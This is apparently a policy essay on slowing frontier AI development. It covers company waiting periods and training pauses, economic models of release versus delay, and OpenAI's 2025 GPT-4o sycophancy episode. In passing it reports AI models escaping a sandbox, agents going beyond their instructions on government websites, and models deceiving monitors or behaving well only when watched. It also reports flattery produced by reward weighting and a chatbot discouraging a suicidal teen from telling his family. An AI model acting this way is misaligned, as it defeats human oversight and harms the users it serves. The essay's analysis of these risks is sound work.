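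Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait for itself, as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise suggests that investors didn't think the steps would cost the company much, though share prices move for many reasons.

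### OpenAI's pauses and thresholds

OpenAI had stopped some of its training before Amodei published either essay. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated computer environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. That level requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI had a reason to slow down regardless of any release date.

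OpenAI paused training for a second time on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites that summer. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Three days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

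OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company delayed Astra, argues for a general rule requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a training run stops unless the developer can show why it is safe enough, rather than continuing unless somebody finds a problem. OpenAI concedes that nobody can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

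OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sorts the company's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. This differs sharply from the early doctrine, in which most of the learning happened through release.

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Constantin reported that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI wants shared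 rules because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, and it said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

A threshold needs a measure, and OpenAI proposed perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words or word fragments, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to those that actually came next, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

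Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model might reach 4. OpenAI calls this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ". It takes little compute to calculate and is hard to fake if the test text is secret and new, which makes it attractive for an agreement between rivals. But it doesn't measure danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, or at deceiving its monitors, without improving its text prediction. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrain pretraining more than the kind of training that OpenAI's September proposal was about.

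Constantin also pointed out that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows the post's title, Downes (2026) called the limit a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair, because the limit can always move and has no starting value. Still, the test of whether people can monitor a model is more specific than anything in OpenAI's earlier promises to change course, and someone could turn it into a measurement.

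OpenAI still favors learning in small steps, and now applies the idea to rules as well as products. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments adopt the safeguards people already agree on, learn from experience and tighten the rules as capabilities grow. For both rules and products, this approach works only if each round of learning finishes before the models change too much.

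### How much time a waiting period gains

The AI Futures Project has modelled how far these measures would push back two milestones. The nearer one is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The later one is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
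|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay adds a median of only two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. All the estimates are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

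The gains are modest because researchers keep using the older model during a wait. If each new model lets a company do research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did, the work done in a 14-day wait would have taken a little over nine days with the new model. The company therefore loses fewer than five days. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations would follow once self-improvement takes off, which would bring the total loss to about four weeks. Waits gain more time when each model is a bigger improvement on the last, and almost none when the older model is nearly as good. The pretraining delay gains so little because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

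Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, his proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would gain less than half a year, even under generous assumptions. To reach his goal, an agency would have to lengthen the wait several times over, or the fifth principle would have to provide most of the extra time.

The 14-day wait has benefits beyond delay. If evaluators discover on the tenth day that a model sabotages code, the company has avoided letting it work on its successor, which is worth far more than ten days of delay. Lifland also values the wait as practice, since a company that has never held back a model from its own researchers may find it difficult to start in an emergency. But the wait ends after 14 days whether or not anyone has learned anything. A capability threshold would hold a model back until the developer shows that it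 has adequate safeguards, whether that takes two days or two years. Somebody has to judge the evidence, however, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough to avoid disputes.

He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies can use for AI research. A cap would slow progress without requiring anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe, but for the same reason it would also slow research that turned out to be harmless.

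### Patel's proposal for 90 days in public

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would amend it so that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use the model for at least 90 days. He thinks that if the whole industry had to follow this rule, developers would learn more about alignment, the public and governments would realize what AI can do, and the leading company would find it harder to accumulate power in secret. He also expects the rule to weaken the race.

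He would let companies delay a model's release after training while they build filters and monitoring. The public version could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to improve their own models during the wait. Under his proposal, for example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos in its own AI research unless Fable, the version for general use, was also available to the public.

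The obvious objection to a compulsory public period is that people could misuse the model. Some people think the best internal models are already too dangerous ever to release, or soon will be. A determined user might keep trying prompts until a model helped with a biological weapon, and monitoring might miss it. The requirement would then expose everyone to the danger in order to make the next model safer.

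Patel replies that a company needs much better control of a model to let it build its successor than to release it to the public. He compares a company that withholds a poorly controlled model from the public but uses it for its own research to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. If monitors can't catch a model helping with a weapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents corrupting the next generation's training data. In his view, self-improvement requires solving all the problems that a release does, and others too.

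Patel's argument is strong where the worry is the model's own behaviour, because a company that can't tell what its agents are doing should not set them to work on their successors. It is weaker where the worry is misuse. A laboratory's researchers aren't trying to make a virus, so a model that gives in to persistent malicious requests might be reasonably safe with them but disastrous if released to the public. Release therefore creates a problem, resisting hostile users, that isn't simply part of safe self-improvement, as Patel's argument requires it to be. Giving defenders early access might reduce the harm from such a release, but it would not remove the conflict.

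AdamYedidia was largely persuaded by the proposal, but he isn't convinced that 90 days of public use without incident would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor. Kwon and Casper describe differences that support this doubt. The public would use a filtered version that refuses AI research, while the company's researchers would use one that does such research constantly and has far greater access. Ninety days of ordinary customer use would therefore not test the behaviour that matters most. Governments would still learn a good deal about what the model can do, which is probably the best reason for the rule.

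The rule could also give companies a reason to rush their releases. A company eager to start on its next model would want its 90 days to begin soon, and each week spent on safeguards before release would delay them. Rivals would also get an early look at each other's best systems, which critics of OpenAI's early launches blamed for speeding up the race. Patel's answer depends on the rule applying to everyone, because then no company could use what it saw to skip its own wait.

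### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is sincere but doesn't want him or the industry to be in charge. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Yet when he wrote his September essay, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf takes this as evidence that Amodei's concern comes second to his business. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt practices it already has.

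Karpf's sharpest criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires them and the penalties for defying them are severe. He asks who would pay evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and have the same skills. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the industry's own funders pay them properly, they aren't independent. Karpf thinks the arrangement would look less like modern banking than like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed.

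Karpf wrote before Amodei's second essay, which answers part of his criticism. A law that requires evaluators and lets the government block a model would provide the enforcement Karpf found missing. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company interested only in protecting itself would be unlikely to ask for that. But until such a law passes, the evaluators depend on Anthropic's goodwill, and their pay would remain a concern even afterwards.

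Other critics think the plan is honest enough but far too small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports the provisions on state law and liability, but his *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) disputes the belief behind them that good choices and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices pressure others to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set a good example from second place, and that also leading a race to superintelligence is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

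Lifland disagrees because he thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower progress, much longer than the US lead over China. A slowdown by American companies alone would therefore use up that lead before the problem was solved. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused to slow down, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

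Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from his estimate of the danger. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers go ahead as fast as they can. He wants them to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready. A gain of four weeks is almost nothing to someone who believes this. But people who think the risk is small and the medical benefits are near can argue that even a few months of delay could lead to deaths. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

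The available evidence can't settle that disagreement, but outsiders can check whether a company slows down at all. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American, doubted that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a worldwide slowdown was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue "full speed ahead". Anthropic has since promised not to do specified research for 14 days. Evaluators with access to its records could check whether it kept that promise.

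## What economic models say about learning from release

The dispute over Patel's 90 days in public was partly about whether ordinary use of an AI model would reveal anything relevant. Economists have studied the more general question of whether society should adopt a technology quickly, gradually or later when it may be harmful and nobody knows yet. Three economic models give different answers, mainly because they assume different ways of finding out. In learning by doing, people discover harms by using the technology, so wider use brings more information. In learning by waiting, information arrives over time, for instance from laboratory tests, however few people use the technology.

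### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a product brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 30 of harm in each period it is used. The expected harm is 0.3 × 30 = 9 per period, so the product's expected value is 10 − 9 = 1 per period if no one learns whether it is harmful. Suppose that one period of public use always reveals any harm.

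| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, can withdraw | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 8 |
| Release now, cannot withdraw | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 2 |
| Wait, tests reveal the harm | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 7 |
| Wait, tests reveal nothing | 0 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 1 |

The second period is worth 7 on average to anyone who has learned the truth, because there is a 70% chance that the product is harmless and people use it. If it is harmful, nobody uses it.

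If the developer can withdraw the product, releasing it now is better than waiting even for perfect tests, because the developer learns the truth either way and release adds a period of use worth 1. If the developer can't withdraw it, waiting for perfect tests is better by 5. When tests reveal nothing, waiting is worse in both cases. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the product can't be withdrawn and tests have more than a one-in-six chance of catching the harm. If that chance is λ, waiting is worth 1 + 6λ, compared with 2 for releasing a product that can't be withdrawn.

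The chance of harm can also reverse the ranking. If it is 40%, the first period of use has an expected value of 10 − 12 = −2. Release with the option to withdraw is then worth −2 + 6 = 4, which is less than the 6 from waiting for perfect tests. But if there are no useful tests, the developer still does better to release at an expected initial loss and learn whether the product is harmful than to give up the product, which is worth 0.

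### Learning by doing

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a two-period model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). A planner who acts for society as a whole chooses a rate of adoption x, between 0 and 1, in each period. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner initially believes that the technology is harmful with probability μ, and values the second period at a fraction δ of the first.

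The crucial assumption is that if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption in that period, x₁. Without any adoption the planner learns nothing. If no harm appears, the planner's estimate of the danger falls to:

μ(1 − x₁) / (1 − μx₁)

With half adoption and no sign of harm, an initial estimate of 30% falls to about 18%.

If the planner can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period is worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b. The planner should adopt the technology everywhere if this is positive and nowhere if it is negative, so the cut-off is:

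μ = (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff formula gives a plus.) With the numbers in the illustration and no discounting, the cut-off is 50%. For a planner who could never learn anything, it would be 33%. Between those two figures, a planner who can learn should release a product that it expects to do net harm at first, because the information is worth more than the initial loss. This is a precise version of the argument that early release is valuable because of what can be learned from it.

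If the planner can't reverse adoption, an intermediate rate can be best. Suppose the developer in the illustration releases the product to half its potential users and can't take it back. There are no useful tests, and halving use halves the chance of discovering the harm.

- The first period is worth half of 1, or 0.5.
- If the product is harmless (70%), everyone uses it in the second period, which adds 0.7 × 10 = 7.
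- If it is harmful and the developer finds out (15%), half the users are stuck with it, which adds 0.15 × 0.5 × (10 − 30) = −1.5.
- If it is harmful and the developer doesn't find out (15%), everyone uses it, which adds 0.15 × (10 − 30) = −3.

The half release is worth a total of 3, compared with 2 for full release and 1 for waiting. This argument for staged release is strongest when the developer can't undo a release. If the developer could withdraw the product, the half release would be worth only 4.5, compared with 8 for full release, because it would give up benefits and information to guard against a mistake that the developer could correct anyway.

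Gans compares learning by doing with what he calls lab learning, in which tests find a harm at a fixed rate regardless of how many people use the technology. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt the technology even without learning anything, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| Effect on early adoption, compared with no learning | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
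| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist who isn't too pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

In Gans's model, an optimistic planner who can't reverse adoption should still hold back at first. *Economic Policy* published the final article in 2025, and its summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, goes too far in describing the precautionary argument as "turned on its head" when only real use reveals harm.

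Gans doesn't claim that learning by doing is always the right assumption. Laboratory tests work well for products that behave much the same in the laboratory and in the world, as drugs and building materials mostly do, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Tests could show that an AI system makes school assessment harder, but not whether pupils will lose motivation or find better ways to learn over several years. A new social media algorithm could look harmless in a short trial but have broader effects once everyone uses it.

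Society can prepare for harms by investing in cybersecurity, retraining or tools against misinformation. In his model, these measures make early adoption less harmful, but they also make the information from it less valuable, since there is less harm left to avoid. When adoption is reversible, a better-prepared society therefore has less reason to hurry a release just to learn from it.

A limited trial or pilot makes it possible to learn from use without a full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, and after a trial decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for a business deciding whether to adopt AI. Greater uncertainty makes it more valuable to delay a commitment the business can't undo,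 but it isn't by itself a reason to do nothing, because it can also make a small pilot more valuable if the potential losses from the pilot are small.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman start from the opposite assumption about learning. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every sector that uses it suffers damage, and some of them can't switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

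Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a rate λ per year, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each quiet year is therefore good news, and the planner's estimate μ of the danger falls over time:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The sectors with the least to lose switch first, and others follow as the danger comes to seem less likely and the technology improves. The best path of adoption is gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

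In the main example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls from 20% to about 8%. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. Adoption should be very slow at first, with only about 3% of sectors switched after 20 years when the same numbers are put into the formula.

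In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it can, surprisingly, be best to adopt a better technology more slowly. If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. One reason is that they assume damages grow in proportion to the technology's quality, as they would if a better language model also wrote better disinformation, so faster growth leads to a larger disaster. The other is that when output grows quickly, most of its value lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up only a small part of the total.

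This result depends heavily on the assumption about damages. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces there, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) show in an appendix to the working paper of the same title that this also holds if damages are fixed and don't grow with quality. The 60-year figure also relies on a growth rate very close to the model's 4% annual discount rate. As growth approaches that rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero. The figure helps show the direction of an effect, but using it as a timetable for AI would be a mistake.

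A company deciding for itself will usually adopt the technology too early, because it bears only part of the damage. It may also start in the wrong sectors. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax that differs by sector could correct both problems if regulators knew the damages in each. With less information, they could let low-damage sectors use the technology freely and make the others wait until it had a longer safety record. This would stage the release by type of use, whereas GPT-2's release was staged by model size.

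Acemoglu and Lensman's model treats years without harm as evidence of safety. That is reasonable for a harm that could happen at any time, but not for one that can't happen until an AI system is capable enough, such as the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The model also assumes that society can't learn from adoption. Gans disputes this, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that letting a few sectors experiment might be worthwhile.

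### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses a level of technology in each period. The level can stand for how widely the company deploys a system or how far it develops one. The company can raise the level or hold it steady, but never lower it. What people know depends on both the level and the time that has passed, so the model can include a side effect that appears only after several years of wide use.

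In the model, the technology is either good or bad, and higher levels of it increase society's gains if it is good and its losses if it is bad. The company may keep an outsized share of the gains or escape some of the losses, so it is more willing than society to take risks. The company also knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't see exactly what the company knows or wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can handle this with a cap. In each period, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose, given the evidence so far, if it controlled the technology itself. The company may go more slowly without penalty. In the half-release illustration, where the developer can't withdraw the product and has no useful tests, the regulator would limit the first release to a little over half the potential users. It would lift the limit if no harm appeared and freeze it if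 harm did.

If the company stays below the cap because it has privately learned something worrying, society has even more reason to want that restraint, since the company is more willing to gamble than society is. If the company goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen anyway. The cap therefore gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however eager it is.

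The regulator would also have a reason to keep to the policy later, which matters because companies often speed up or slow down in the hope of getting easier rules. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, this cap is the only rule that both has the worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to switch partway through to a rule that is at least as good in every case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo get the same results when society can use the extra time to make a dangerous technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws.

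The result depends on the assumption that companies err only by being too eager to release. A cap can hold back such a company, but it can't make an overcautious one release a useful product. The model also includes only one company, which can't break the rule. It gives the form of the best policy but not the level of the cap, which would require estimates of the danger and of how quickly people learn. Still, the model supports limits that respond to evidence over a delay set in advance, such as Amodei's waiting period.

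Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. Their description of what happened is fair, but it is weaker evidence that a pause was the wrong choice at the time, since even the product in the illustration, with a 30% chance of being harmful, turns out to be harmless 70% of the time.

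### Rivals, successors and catastrophe

Each of the three models has either a single decision-maker or a company whose rivals never respond. If a release makes rivals hurry, as critics argue ChatGPT's launch did, withdrawing the product doesn't slow them down again. In the illustration, the 8 for a release that the developer can undo would have to be lower to account for the harm from that acceleration.

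Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, who also co-wrote the speed-limit paper, model two rival companies in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Each develops a technology until it decides to stop for good, and development risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. When the danger is high enough, each would like to stop, but only if the other stops too. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out only after a delay, both may keep going until disaster is certain, because neither can count on the other to notice and copy its restraint in time.

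In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can pause and resume development while safety improves at a fixed rate. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and both can be stable in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if a company can keep its latest capabilities secret until it deploys them, because the company can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This suggests that prompt release helps by showing competitors what capabilities a company has, a benefit that Gans's model leaves out. Outside evaluators could provide the same information without a release.

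Internal use can also make waiting less valuable. In the illustration, the first period of waiting is worth 0 because nobody uses the product. But an AI company may use a model internally while it delays the release. If internal use carried a third of the harm of public use and brought society no benefit, it would subtract 0.3 × 10 = 3, reducing the value of waiting for perfect tests from 7 to 4. The speed-limit model can cover this case if the cap applies to development, but the regulator would then have to be able to monitor what happens inside the company.

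The three models also treat the technology as a single thing that is either harmful or not, so what people learn about it stays true. But AI companies replace their systems every few months, and each new system may have new faults. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a series of increasingly capable systems and separates two dangers. State hazard is the danger of operating a system, which adds up every month it runs. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable system, which depends on how far capability rises, not how fast.

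This distinction is a problem for iterative deployment because, in Gan's model, dividing the same rise in capability into ten small steps doesn't reduce the total step hazard, and taking longer adds state hazard. Small steps help only if people use the time between them to learn how to make the next model safer. Their value therefore depends mainly on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

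Gan works through a scenario with a limit of about 5% a month on the danger from the whole industry, and a deadline of 30 months for AI to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. Without safety research, the danger from operating the final model would be 57 times the limit. At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, reducing the danger to the limit would take at least 17 months with all available computing power devoted to safety. If the research were less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule could meet both the limit and the deadline.

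These figures follow from pessimistic judgments by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%. Gan also assumes that half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, and suggests that this half could come from studying deployed models. The scenario includes this growth even in a plan that gives customers no computing power for 30 months. If that learning stopped when customers lost access, the minimum of 17 months would rise to about 21.

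A catastrophe also removes the main advantage of a reversible release. Withdrawing a product prevents harm in the second period but not in the first. In the illustration, the figure of 8 for release already includes a 30% chance of 30 in harm, suffered once. This is acceptable if society can absorb the loss, but not if the first failure kills everyone. Gans sets such risks aside and concentrates on jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity. Acemoglu and Lensman include large damages, but they treat a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the same average size, and note that more caution about risk could change the results considerably.

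### The facts that decide between release and waiting

The illustration can combine the conditions that matter most. Let q be the chance that public use reveals a harm, r the chance that the developer then manages to withdraw the product, and λ, as before, the chance that tests would have revealed the harm without a release. Avoiding the harm in the second period saves 0.3 × (30 − 10) = 6, so:

value of releasing now = 2 + 6qr

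value of waiting = 1 + 6λ

Suppose public use reveals 60% of harms and the developer succeeds in withdrawing the product 90% of the time. Releasing now is worth 5.24. Waiting is better if tests would have caught 80% of the harms, because it is then worth 5.8, but worse if they would have caught only 60%, because it is then worth 4.6. People who agree about a model's benefits and dangers can therefore disagree about releasing it because they differ over how good the tests are.

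The value of q depends on the kind of harm. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, but they have little chance of noticing that a model behaves well only while people watch. For r, a hosted model has a large advantage over open weights, which nobody can recall. But the developer must also be willing to act. In the illustration, a company that kept the whole benefit of 10 but bore less than a third of the harm would lose less than 10, so it would still profit from selling the product after everyone knew it was harmful.

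The amount that tests can reveal without a release is probably the hardest of the three to estimate, because it can change from one generation of AI models to the next. OpenAI argues that lessons from one model improve the tests for its successor, though some critics doubt this. If OpenAI is right, releasing today's model would raise λ for the next one, and waiting would gradually become the better choice as the tests improved. None of the three economic models includes this effect.

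## Whether public use revealed what testing had missed

OpenAI's first argument for releasing early is that real use exposes faults that testing misses. The first substantial evidence came from GPT-3. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which OpenAI published almost two years after opening the API, reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model. OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, which spread misleading political content, and had designed its rules and monitoring with them in mind. But much of the misuse it found was of other kinds, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

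OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because people running influence operations had previously written long misleading articles by hand. When it allowed longer texts in a pilot, it found that the limits had hardly affected how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

As with the monitoring of GPT-2, these findings cover only the people OpenAI could catch, so influence operations may have been rare or well hidden. Still, the case for learning from public use is strongest for misuse. A tester can find out whether a model will write medical spam, but not how many people want it to. Similarly, tests could estimate how much GPT-4 would help the state-linked hackers whom OpenAI and Microsoft later shut out, but only account records could show which hackers were using it and for what.

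Monitoring mostly finds what a company has decided to look for. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that in early 2025 the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of distress among users.

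### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the cause in two post-mortems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter and earlier of the two, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the training in more detail. OpenAI updates a chat model partly through reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users'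 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 in users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more common. The change happens when the ratings count for more than a third of the total, and people adjusting the weights might not notice that they had passed that point.

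OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Results from its offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old one. The users with the new version liked it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day, a measure that the product team watched closely.

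The experts who tried the model by hand were less happy with it, though accounts of their warning differ. OpenAI wrote that some found the behaviour slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified the problem before the public saw it.

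OpenAI launched anyway because the test users had responded well, and it later called this "the wrong call." ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, and the most vocal of them complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential. On Sunday night, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

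This was an impressive demonstration of what a developer can do with a hosted model. But the version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Complaints had exposed an absurd degree of flattery within days, but a milder form had been in use for a month and remained the default. People who found the flattery annoying or funny posted about it, while those who believed it had much less reason to complain.

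OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (made-up information) block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase for volunteers and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The failure led directly to these changes, but most of them gave the company better ways to act on information it could already have had.

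### Users in distress

The first warning of more serious trouble came in March 2025, before the April update. Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital, and three died.

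Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A test that checks the answer to a single alarming question would not detect this decline.

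In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called Raine's death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

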